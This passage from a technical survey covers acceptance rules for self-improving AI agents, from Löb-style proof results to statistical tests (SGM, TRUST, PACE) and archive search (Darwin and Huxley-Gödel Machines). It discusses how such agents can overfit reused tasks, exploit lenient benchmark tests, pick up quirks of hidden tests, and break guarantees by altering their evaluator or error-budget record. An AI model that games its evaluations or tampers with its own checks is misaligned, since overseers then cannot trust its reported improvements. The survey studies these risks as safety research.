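Under a natural rule, a program accepts a successor only with a proof that the successor and all later ones will take the chocolate. Such a program cannot accept a copy of itself, because it would have to prove that all its future proofs are right. Payor instead calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good. The program can easily prove that it meets this definition, because it takes the chocolate and its code accepts a successor only after finding the required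 proof. It can therefore accept a copy of itself.

Whether the whole line of successors takes the chocolate still depends on the theory being sound. The program no longer has to prove soundness, so its designers have to assume it. Payor acknowledges that the method is also brittle. The program rejects a successor that accepts others based on a proof that a proof of their goodness exists, even though such a successor is safe if the theory is sound.

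Demski and colleagues have a theorem that covers agents that maximize expected utility and do not know what they will later choose. It replaces their earlier assumption that the agent faces no coordination problems with several more specific ones:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation.
- The environment rewards the agent's behaviour and not the way it thinks.
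- The agent knows its own decision procedure, though not the decisions it will produce.
- Learning about one decision does not change which action is best in another.
- The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as if it already knew the best choice.

Under these conditions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues criticize the last assumption, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

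A later unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong about this. If its estimate is too low by at most ε, self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. Errors in the other steps of the argument add to this amount without multiplying it. The manuscript also argues that the average error shrinks to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds.

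An agent's average error can shrink to zero even if the agent never stops making serious mistakes, for example if it makes a bad modification at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The manuscript's most general version also requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often. The agent does not have to try irreversible self-modifications, because it can learn their value by behaving as the modified agent would. But some ordinary actions, such as erasing the user's disk, are also too dangerous to try even once.

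In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski describes another possible improvement, suggested by Scott Garrabrant, which is to let the same agent communicate with itself across different situations. This might help with the red and green buttons, where the agent chooses red because it has to guess what it does the other time.

### Comparing the proposals

Many of these results concern agents that do not maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents act when they can prove that an action achieves a goal, and Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that they are not utility maximizers. Fallenstein and Soares's agent compares expected utilities, but it accepts any improvement on its default instead of looking for the best action. Hibbard also argues that proofs about the environment depend on assumed probabilities and are therefore no more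 reliable than statistical calculations.

| Proposal | Does strength survive endless rewrites? | Can the system still act? | Does it cover agents that maximize expected utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, but only if κ is not an ordinary number | Yes, but it may postpone a goal forever | No |
| Endless sequence with full trust | Never below a fixed level, but the theories are not true of ordinary numbers | Yes, with the same risk of postponement | No |
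| Endless sequence with limited trust | Never below a fixed level, and the theories are sound | Yes | Partly: it compares discounted rewards with a default |
| Successor that thinks but does not act | Yes, for the proof searcher | Only through code that never changes | No |
| Probabilistic reflection | It has no weaker levels, but it is not feasible to compute | It may postpone a goal forever | Not by itself |
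| Logical induction | In the limit, if the algorithm stays the same | It supplies beliefs, not a rule for acting | Not by itself |
| Löb-safe logics | They avoid the contradiction but do not settle this | They need a separate rule for acting | Not by themselves |
| Payor's definition of "good" | Yes, for copies of the same program | Yes | No |
| Demski and colleagues' theorem | The agent has no reason to rewrite itself | Yes | Yes, under strong assumptions |

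The endless sequence with limited trust comes closest to what an improvement operator needs, because the agent can keep approving rewrites that earn more reward than its default. However, every rewrite still requires a proof about expected rewards, and nobody knows how to produce one for a system like a large language model.

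## Accepting changes on statistical evidence

Most people who build self-improving agents use a greedy rule, which keeps a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent on a small set of stored tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that nearly all the effort in this field has gone into better improvers, while the greedy rule has not changed.

### Why keeping the higher score fails

Suppose the coding agent and 20 candidates all have a 58% chance of solving each of the 100 stored tasks, so none of the candidates is an improvement. Each candidate still has about a 47% chance of outscoring the agent. If the greedy rule selects the highest-scoring of the 20, that candidate will on average have solved about 67 tasks, nine more than the expected 58, purely by luck.

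That score can then lead to the opposite mistake of rejecting a real improvement. If the system records 67 as the new incumbent's score, a later, better candidate with a true success rate of 62% has only about one chance in eight of beating it.

Reusing the same tasks adds a bias that averaging over repeated runs does not remove. The improver reads the logs of failed tasks and writes changes in response, so the agent's instructions may fit only those 100 tasks. ZayxShawn compares the agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whichever ones succeed. Adding tasks helps slowly, because halving the noise takes four times as many.

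ZayxShawn measured the damage with small language models that answer questions such as school maths problems. In each round, a second model proposed an edit to the agent's prompt. The greedy rule used the same 40 problems every time, and each accepted edit was then checked on a separate set of 120. When no large improvement was available and the agent's answers varied from run to run, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run on the maths problems, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest lost none, although none of its accepted edits helped. With only 120 problems, some edits were probably misclassified, but too few to explain such high rates.

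The greedy rule can accept an edit on very little evidence. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes an agent that writes programs to solve problems. In round 17, the improver suggested that the agent finish once its program would pass the first example. On 40 validation problems, the new version did better on four, worse on two and the same on 34. If each of the six changed results had been equally likely to be better or worse, at least four would have been better 34% of the time. The greedy rule accepted the edit because the average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, but the score on held-out problems fell.

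### Two early rules based on results

In the 1990s, before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber and his colleagues worked on the success-story criterion, a rule for undoing changes. The system keeps a list of the changes still in force. At checkpoints, it calculates its reward per step since each change. These rates must rise from the oldest change to the newest, and the rate since the oldest change must exceed the rate over the system's whole life. If either condition fails, the system undoes the most recent change and checks again.

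For example, suppose a system has earned 1,000 units of reward in 10,000 steps, or 0.10 per step. Since its first change, at step 4,000, it has earned 0.13 per step. Since its second, at step 8,000, it has earned 0.12. The system undoes the second change and keeps the first.

The criterion measures each change by everything that has happened since, including the effects of later changes, so a change that only makes later learning faster can still pass. But it does not bound the chance of error. For example, if the tasks happen to become easier just after a change, the change looks like a success.

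PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2011, searches for a new task together with a change to its solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver fails the new task and the changed solver solves both that task and every earlier task on its list. This prevents forgetting on the listed tasks if the checks are reliable, but the list keeps growing, and performance on other tasks may still fall.

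### Evidence as a bet

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) requires evidence for every change, as the original does, but accepts statistical evidence instead of proof. Wu and colleagues published it in October 2025 and have since revised it. It also has less to establish. The evidence needs to show only that the candidate scores higher than the incumbent on a stated range of tasks, whereas the original machine had to prove that switching beats continuing to search. An attempt to adopt a change has five steps:

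1. The improver proposes candidates and may screen them on development tasks in any way.
2. The system chooses one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring method and the way of sampling tasks.
3. It gives the attempt a number, *k*, and reserves an error level α*ₖ*, which is the largest chance of wrong acceptance that it will allow.
4. It runs both versions on newly sampled tasks and adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that level.
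5. It records the level as spent, even if the attempt fails.

Running the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks prevents an easy batch from favouring one of them. Each task gives a result *X*, which is +1 if only the candidate solves the task, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The true gain, μ, is the average of *X* over the whole range of tasks. Accepting a candidate is wrong if μ is zero or negative.

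To measure the evidence, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the candidate at even odds. Before each task, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money in hand. If λ is 1/2, the money grows by half when only the candidate succeeds and halves when only the incumbent succeeds. After *n* tasks, the gambler has:

*E*ₙ = (1 + λ*X*₁) × (1 + λ*X*₂) × … × (1 + λ*X*ₙ)

The gambler's wealth is an e-value. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds $1. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the candidate is better.

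The system accepts the candidate if the gambler's money reaches 1/α, which is $20 for a level of 5%. If the candidate is no better, the game is fair, so the gambler can't leave with more than the starting $1 on average. But if the chance of ever reaching $20 were above 5%, the gambler could stop there and leave with more than 5% × $20 = $1 on average. So the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Statisticians call this bound Ville's inequality.

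The bound holds however often the system checks the running total, so the system can stop testing as soon as the total reaches the threshold. Tests with this property are called "anytime-valid". An ordinary test with a fixed number of tasks loses its guarantee if the system checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look favourable.

The size of the stake never affects the guarantee, but it does affect whether the gambler's money grows. If exactly one version succeeds on every task and λ is 0.2, the money tends to grow in the long run only when μ is above about 0.10. With a smaller gain, the wins do not make up for the losses. The system can divide the first dollar among several stake sizes, but it must choose the division before it sees the results.

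### The error budget

To stop errors from adding up over a long run, SGM sets a total budget δ for the whole run and divides it among the attempts. One such division is:

α*ₖ* = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the levels add up to δ × (1 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/3 − …). Everything after the 1 cancels, so the sum over an endless run is exactly δ. For a budget of 5%, the level is 2.5% for the first attempt, about 0.83% for the second and about 0.012% for the twentieth.

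The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most δ:

1. Consider the moment just before the tests in attempt *k*. The candidate and incumbent are now fixed, so the candidate either is an improvement or is not, even though nobody knows which.
2. If it is an improvement, accepting it cannot be wrong. If it is not, the chance of accepting it is at most α*ₖ*.
3. So, whatever happened earlier, the chance of a wrong acceptance at attempt *k* is at most α*ₖ*.
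4. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is no greater than the sum of the chances at each attempt, which is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = δ.

The attempts do not have to be independent. Earlier results can influence which candidates the improver proposes, as long as the test of each new candidate is valid given everything that came before. If the scoring method and range of tasks also stay fixed, the probability that every accepted change raises the expected score is at least 1 − δ.

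The system must count every attempt. If it crashed and restarted at *k* = 1, it would use the same budget twice. It also needs new evidence for each candidate. Wu and colleagues show that this evidence can come from a fixed pool of tasks if the system draws a new random sample after freezing the candidate. The guarantee then covers only the score on that pool, so the agent could keep improving there without getting better at anything else.

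### How many tests a small gain needs

For a test with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is enough to accept a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β:

*n* > (2/μ²) × [√log(1/α*ₖ*) + √log(1/β)]²

Here log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the budget is 5% and the system must have a 90% chance of accepting a candidate that really solves two more tasks in every hundred, so μ = 0.02 and β = 0.1. At the first attempt, α₁ is 0.025 and the formula gives 5,000 × (1.92 + 1.52)², or about 59,000 paired tests. At the twentieth, it gives about 102,000.

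| True gain | First attempt | 20th attempt | 1,000th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 590 | 1,020 | 1,580 |
| 2 points | 59,000 | 102,000 | 158,000 |
| 1 point | 236,000 | 409,000 | 631,000 |

Later attempts must meet a stricter standard, but this raises the number of tests only moderately, since the thousandth attempt needs less than three times as many as the first. Small gains are the main reason so many tests are needed, because detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many.

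These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The formula has to work even if the two versions disagree on nearly every task, which makes the results as noisy as possible. Suppose instead that the candidate alone solves 6% of tasks, the incumbent alone solves 4%, and they agree on the rest. The gain is still two points, but about 2,600 pairs would be enough at the first attempt, by a standard approximation.

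An agent that keeps improving must eventually look for smaller gains, because a success rate cannot rise by two points more than 50 times. If the agent also has a fixed limit on the number of tests per attempt, its shrinking error levels will eventually stop it from accepting changes. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a limit of *N* results that are each +1 or −1, the chance of accepting even a real improvement is at most 2^*N* times α*ₖ*. The error levels have a finite sum, so the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is also finite. For *N* = 512, the bound is far too large to predict when the agent will stop. The agent may avoid stopping if it uses more tests per attempt as the run goes on.

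### What SGM gained in controlled runs

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a problem with known answers. A program calculated 36 integrals numerically, and its score was the share it got right within a given tolerance. The program had seven possible settings, and each run started from one of them and considered 40 moves to nearby settings. They did 2,000 runs for each tolerance. The simplest rule compared two settings on eight sampled integrals and kept the better one. SGM used the same comparison as a screen, then ran further tests on the settings that passed.

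| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | 5% level for each test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | 5% level for each test | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | SGM | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |

With the looser tolerance, screening alone led to a wrong acceptance in 76.5% of runs, but the final score was only about two points lower, probably because a later move could undo a bad one. SGM removed these errors but used almost nine times the resources. With the stricter tolerance, screening alone led to no wrong acceptances. These runs also show no benefit from an error budget for the whole run, since a 5% level for each test did just as well with fewer tests.

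The budget did make a difference in a second set of simulations, where the true gains were smaller and the results noisier. In one setting, where the largest possible gain was 0.10, testing each change at the 5% level led to a wrong acceptance in 3.95% of runs, compared with 0.15% for SGM. But SGM accepted only 0.32 useful changes per run instead of 1.30, and the errors it avoided were mostly harmless, since nearly all were changes with no effect. By the tenth attempt, SGM had less than a 5% chance of accepting a gain of 0.10 from at most 512 results. No other test with the same error level and number of results could have raised that chance above 15%.

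SGM has also accepted a change to a real learning system. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, then tested candidates that continued its training at different learning rates. In 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, the first candidate was right and the incumbent wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times. SGM adopted the candidate, and accuracy on held-out images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had looked slightly better in development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so SGM rejected it. Two attempts are too few to test a guarantee about long runs. The revised paper no longer counts some earlier results as certified improvements, because the published confidence bounds do not support them.

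### Limiting the share of harmful acceptances

SGM treats a run with 19 good changes and one bad one as a failure. Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are seriously harmful, meaning that they lower the true score by at least ε (10 percentage points in their experiments). A run with one harmful change among 20 accepted has a share of 5%, and a run with no accepted changes has a share of zero.

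TRUST has a budget *q* for this share. Let *B* be the budget left and *R* the number of changes accepted so far. In each round, the system spends a fraction ρ of *B*, and the test gets this error level, up to a fixed maximum:

α = ρ*B*(*R* + 1)

Dividing *q* = 30% equally over 30 rounds gives each round 1 percentage point. This allows an error level of 1% before the first acceptance. After four acceptances, it allows 5%, because one bad change is a smaller share of five or more accepted changes than of one.

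The guarantee follows from the same reasoning. The system accepts a harmful candidate with probability at most α. If it accepts one, the run has at least *R* + 1 acceptances, so this one adds at most 1/(*R* + 1) to the final share. The expected addition is therefore at most α/(*R* + 1), which is the amount spent, and the system never spends more than *q*.

Before each test, a language model reads the proposal and the history and decides whether to set the significance level above or below the default. The guarantee holds even if the model chooses badly, because the system fixes the level before the results are available. In one comparison, the average final score was 44.9% with the model's advice and 43.8% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

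TRUST also handles reused tasks differently from SGM. Each round, it draws up to 40 tasks from the same pool of 200, and the improver gets feedback on them. After ten rounds, about 89% of the pool will have appeared at least once. The test therefore requires stronger results on tasks it has used before. The size of this correction is β, which is different from the β in the sample-size formula.

Gao and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the correction is large enough. With the parameters they use, a candidate that is truly 10 points worse than the incumbent must still look at least 8 points worse, on average, on the reused tasks. The guarantee fails if the improver has learned those tasks well enough to hide more than 2 points of the loss. They give no way to estimate the right β from data. In one of their settings, the share of accepted changes that brought no gain fell from 23% without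 the correction to 10% with the standard β and 0% with a β three times as large.

They compared acceptance rules on three benchmarks (two of question answering and one of programming) with two language models. Each of the six combinations had five runs of 30 rounds, and each run started from an agent with planted weaknesses. Averaged over the six combinations, the results on held-out tasks were as follows:

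| Rule | Gain in points | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST reduced the share of useless or harmful acceptances, meaning accepted changes that failed to raise the test score, from 45.59% to 2.78%. This measure is stricter than the one in its guarantee. TRUST's final result was only about one point better than the greedy rule's. The greedy rule partly made up for its mistakes by accepting half of all improving candidates, although its score fell about five points from its peak in a typical run. PACE made fewer wrong acceptances than TRUST but gained 2.4 points less.

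SGM's poor results follow from its small sample size. With 40 tasks, the Hoeffding test accepts a candidate only if it leads by about 32 points in the first round, or about 52 in the last. An operator with thousands of tasks per attempt would get very different results.

TRUST's formal guarantee is rather weak by comparison. With *q* = 30%, it allows nearly a third of accepted changes to lower the score by at least 10 points each. It does not count smaller losses, so five accepted changes that each lose 5 points would lower the score by 25 points, yet none of them would count as harmful.

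### What the other methods guarantee

Repeated small losses were already a known danger in medical software. In 2021, Feng and colleagues studied rules for approving updates to medical prediction models, according to Wu and colleagues. If regulators let each version be slightly worse than the last, quality can decline over a series of approvals. Feng and colleagues called this decline bio-creep. Their rules compare updates with previously approved models and limit the number or proportion of bad approvals. They also noticed that rules with a strict error budget gradually lose the power to approve good updates.

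High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, is an earlier method for systems that learn from rewards. It uses records of past behaviour to estimate how much reward a new policy would earn, and limits the chance that the true amount is below a level the user chooses. The method can make repeated updates, but Wu and colleagues warn that guaranteeing each update does not guarantee the whole run.

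PACE uses the gambler's bet with a stake of 1/2 and accepts a candidate when the gambler's money reaches $20, so each candidate that is no better has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. Over 100 such candidates, it could accept up to five on average. ZayxShawn tried an error budget for the whole run but dropped it because it sometimes missed the only real improvement. In the experiment with a harmful instruction planted in the prompt, PACE removed the instruction and accepted nothing else, whereas 30% to 42% of the greedy rule's acceptances brought no gain. When the planted instruction did less harm, PACE recovered 14 of the 18 available points.

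PACE's large stake makes it poor at finding small gains. The gambler's money grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks that only one version solves. The guarantee also does not fully cover reusing the 40 problems, which ZayxShawn treats as something to check by experiment.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, an architecture that builds on SGM's test and a fixed error budget. SEA keeps the language model frozen and changes only the instructions, tools and code around it. Sengupta's main concern is that most statistical guarantees assume the data come from outside the learner, whereas a self-improving agent may produce its own training data and tests. The guarantee then loses its justification, though the result may still be true. SEA includes corrections for this problem, but Sengupta leaves it as an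 open conjecture whether the guarantees still hold.

On 52 software repair tasks, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. However, Sengupta skipped the test for accepting changes to the surrounding code in these runs because it took too long. The gains are therefore weak evidence about whether that test works.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Safe Harness*) gives a rule that requires a large enough gain on tasks the agent used to fail and limits the average change on tasks it used to complete. For example, suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks. A change adds 5 points to the overall score by fixing some of those failures, and shifts the success rate on the other 60% by at most 5 points on average. Even if all the shifts are losses, they lower the overall score by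 at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the net gain is at least 2. The rule then subtracts an allowance for estimation error and accepts the change only if the result is positive.

These minimum gains add up over a run, with a limited chance that any of the underlying estimates is wrong. But treating every shift as a loss creates a score ceiling above which no change can be accepted. If the agent fails 6% of its tasks, the permitted shift is 5 points and the allowance for error is 2, the ceiling is 100 − 0.94 × 5 − 2, or 93.3%. The agent already scores 94%, so it could never get another change accepted. Cai and colleagues show that a rule based on each candidate's measured losses can go beyond this ceiling, though testing may require more resources as the remaining gains get smaller.

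| Method | What it limits | Important condition |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement | The chance that an update earns less than a chosen amount | Past records cover the new policy's behaviour, and the environment does not change |
| Feng and colleagues' rules | The number or proportion of bad approvals | New data arrive to monitor the models |
| PACE | The chance of accepting each candidate that is no better | Reusing tasks does not favour the candidate |
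| SGM | The chance of any wrong acceptance in the run | Each test is valid after the candidate is frozen |
| SEA | The same chance as SGM, if its conjecture is true | The guarantee survives when the agent produces its own data |
| TRUST | The expected share of acceptances that cost at least ε | Reusing tasks hides no more than the correction allows |
| Cai and colleagues' rule | The chance that the total gain is less than the sum of the minimum gains | The validation tasks represent what users ask for |

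### What a better test cannot supply

None of these methods guarantees that the system will find an improvement. Cai and colleagues show that even a perfect test can only accept good changes if the improver proposes them. If each proposal independently has a 1% chance of being good enough, 50 proposals have only about a 40% chance of including a good one, and no acceptance rule can raise that figure. They also construct a case in which the first accepted update really improves the agent's score but leaves it unable to produce another acceptable change. Testing how well the new version does its tasks would not detect this.

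These tests also do not show that the measured score is the right one. More testing reduces the effect of luck but does not correct a bad choice of tasks. If no files change during the stored repair tasks, the indexed search tool could pass any of these tests with strong evidence and still give users stale answers. With enough data, a statistical rule would accept all five harmful updates in the ten-task example. SGM's guarantee also requires that candidates cannot change the evaluator or the record of the error budget.

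## Keeping many versions and judging them by their descendants

Accepting a bad change is harmful when the new version replaces the old one, because every later change builds on it. A system can avoid this by storing its versions in an archive and letting any of them be the parent of the next. The search then has no single current version, and no one has to choose which version to use until the search ends.

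*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) described the best-known system of this kind, the DGM. It uses test scores in place of the Gödel machine's proof that a change is useful, and it keeps weak versions as well as strong ones.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The versions in the archive are coding agents that share a frozen language model and differ only in the code around it, such as prompts, tools and the order of work. The first agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages.

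A round on SWE-bench has five steps:

1. **Parent selection.** The system draws a parent at random, with probabilities proportional to a weight *w* (see below).
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with the hidden tests for that task and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
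3. **Self-edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Evaluation.** The child tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it then solves over 40% and ranks in the archive's top two, it tries another 140.
5. **Storage.** The archive keeps the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The weight is:

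*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 after four children. An agent that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05. Strong agents are therefore more likely to be selected, but their advantage shrinks as they accumulate children. Only an agent with a perfect score has no chance of selection.

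As an acceptance rule, the storage step is close to complete but does little to ensure soundness. The agents cannot change this rule or the formula for choosing parents.

### Scores, ablations and cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included a tool that replaces a chosen string instead of the whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best. These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9% at that time.

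Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Design | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Have the first agent make every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

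The last design made no progress on Polyglot, but it is a weak baseline because it adopts any child that can still edit code. Always modifying the highest scorer is closer to the greedy rule, and the DGM beat that design by about 10 points on SWE-bench. None of these designs keeps one incumbent and requires statistical evidence for each change, so the experiment does not show whether an archive is better than a careful acceptance rule.

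The full DGM also had a larger budget. One SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for either the design without an archive or the one in which the first agent makes every modification. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its results on that benchmark were fairly stable.

With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well. It scored 36.8% with the same model, about three exercises more than the first agent's 35.6%.

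### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility as a benchmark. OpenAI, which created it, audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests require details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imports a function called *get_annotation*, a name the problem description never mentions. Other tests check for features the description does not mention. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, presumably from training.

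The tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents and would have rejected many that passed the tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, although it had earlier judged the error rate to be relatively low.

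A test that rejects correct solutions tends to lower the score of every version in the DGM, so it wastes effort more than it misleads the search. Lenient tests are worse, because the search then favours agents whose code passes, whether or not a maintainer would want it. Memorized fixes cannot by themselves explain the rise from 20% to 50%, since all the agents used the same frozen model. But the search may favour changes that help the model recall those fixes. o1 is also given the hidden tests in the diagnosis step, so it could pass their quirks on to the agent's code.

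Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of solutions written for particular tests. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, which is better evidence that the gains weren't specific to SWE-bench. The agents probably got better at programming, but the 30-point gain on SWE-bench is a poor measure of how much better they would be at maintaining software.

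### Why the best scorer may be a poor parent

An agent's value as a parent depends on what its descendants will achieve, but a benchmark score measures only how well the agent does its tasks now. For example, an agent might score well because of many special cases that make its code hard to change, while a weaker agent with simpler code might leave more room for improvement. Two ancestors of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that required each change to raise the score would have rejected both.

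Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, propose scoring each version by its descendants. They borrow the idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants, from the biologist Julian Huxley. Their measure, clade-metaproductivity or CMP, is:

CMP(*a*) = E[ *U*(the version finally chosen from the clade of *a*) ]

Here *U* is the true score, and E averages over the ways the rest of the search could go. If a version has a high CMP, its clade is likely to contain a very good version by the end of the search, as long as the final selection rule can identify it.

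Nobody knows this value during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling all the tests taken by the version and its descendants so far:

estimated CMP(*a*) = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

It then chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing known good options against uncertain ones. For each version, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + *S*), τ(1 + *F*)), where *S* and *F* are the clade's passes and failures, and it modifies the version with the highest draw. The draws for a clade with few tests vary widely, so it sometimes picks a new version before there is much evidence that the version is good. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, so the draws vary less towards the end and the search concentrates on the clades with the best results.

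HGM also creates and tests versions in separate steps. After *N* tests, it creates another version only if *N*^0.6 is at least the number of versions it already has, which allows about 16 versions after 100 tests and 55 after 800. Otherwise, it tests an existing version on one more task, choosing the version by Thompson sampling on each version's own results. It can therefore stop testing a version that keeps failing, whereas the DGM tests each child on a fixed batch of tasks.

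### An example with two parents

Suppose versions A and B have each had two children, with these test results:

| Version | Its own tests | Its children's tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

A rule that always modifies the higher scorer picks A. The DGM's formula gives A a weight of 0.167 and B a weight of 0.090, so in a choice between the two it picks A about 65% of the time. HGM, which compares the clades, would pick B about 80% of the time at the start of its budget and about 95% of the time with a quarter of the budget left.

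In a real run, the children would also be candidates, and B's stronger child might be a better choice than B. The estimate averages over the clade, while the CMP depends on the version finally chosen from it, so a clade with one excellent descendant and many poor ones gets a low estimate. HGM reduces this problem by testing strong versions more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

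### How well the clade estimate predicts later success

After the runs, Wang and colleagues tested how well HGM's estimate predicted the highest measured score among each version's descendants. They calculated the correlation between the two, then did the same for the benchmark scores that guide the DGM and SICA, a 2025 system that always modifies its best version so far. A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. To keep the estimate from including the result it was meant to predict, they removed each version's own tests and the entire branch that contained its best descendant.

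| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Benchmark score (DGM) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade estimate (HGM) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures count a prediction more heavily if it rests on more tests. The clade estimate does better in every column, though it beats SICA's score only slightly in the unweighted SWE-bench comparison. The outcome it predicts is also noisy, because a descendant can look excellent after a few lucky tests. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents did very well on their first ten tasks and then their scores dropped quickly. The results of easy tasks arrive first because those tasks finish sooner.

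Better predictions brought only a small gain in the final score. With 800 tests on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM's best agent solved 56.7%, the DGM's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%, all up from 40%. HGM's lead over the DGM is two tasks. The saving in computing time is more convincing, since HGM used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, HGM raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, its starting agent 34.8% and the human-designed SWE-agent 39.6%.

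### When the true clade measure imitates a Gödel machine

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues states that access to the true CMP is enough to implement a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the true score of the final version matters, and the system earns no reward before the end.
- Tests are repeatable, so a version's expected result on a task does not depend on when it runs or what happened before.
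- The machine knows the utility function fully, and its search for proofs uses none of the budget.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

In this setting, the machine holds one parent and one child at a time. If it accepts the child, the child becomes the next parent. Otherwise, the old parent produces another child. The machine cannot go back to earlier versions, so every version it can still create will descend from the one it picks now. The expected final score after picking a version is therefore that version's CMP. The machine picks the version with the higher CMP and keeps the parent if they are equal.

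The assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem difficult, since his machine had only one lifetime and had to spend part of it searching for proofs. Knowing the true CMP also amounts to knowing how well all later modifications will turn out on average. The theorem is a reason to estimate CMP, but it does not bound how much worse HGM's choices are when it relies on an estimate.

### Archive search in 2026

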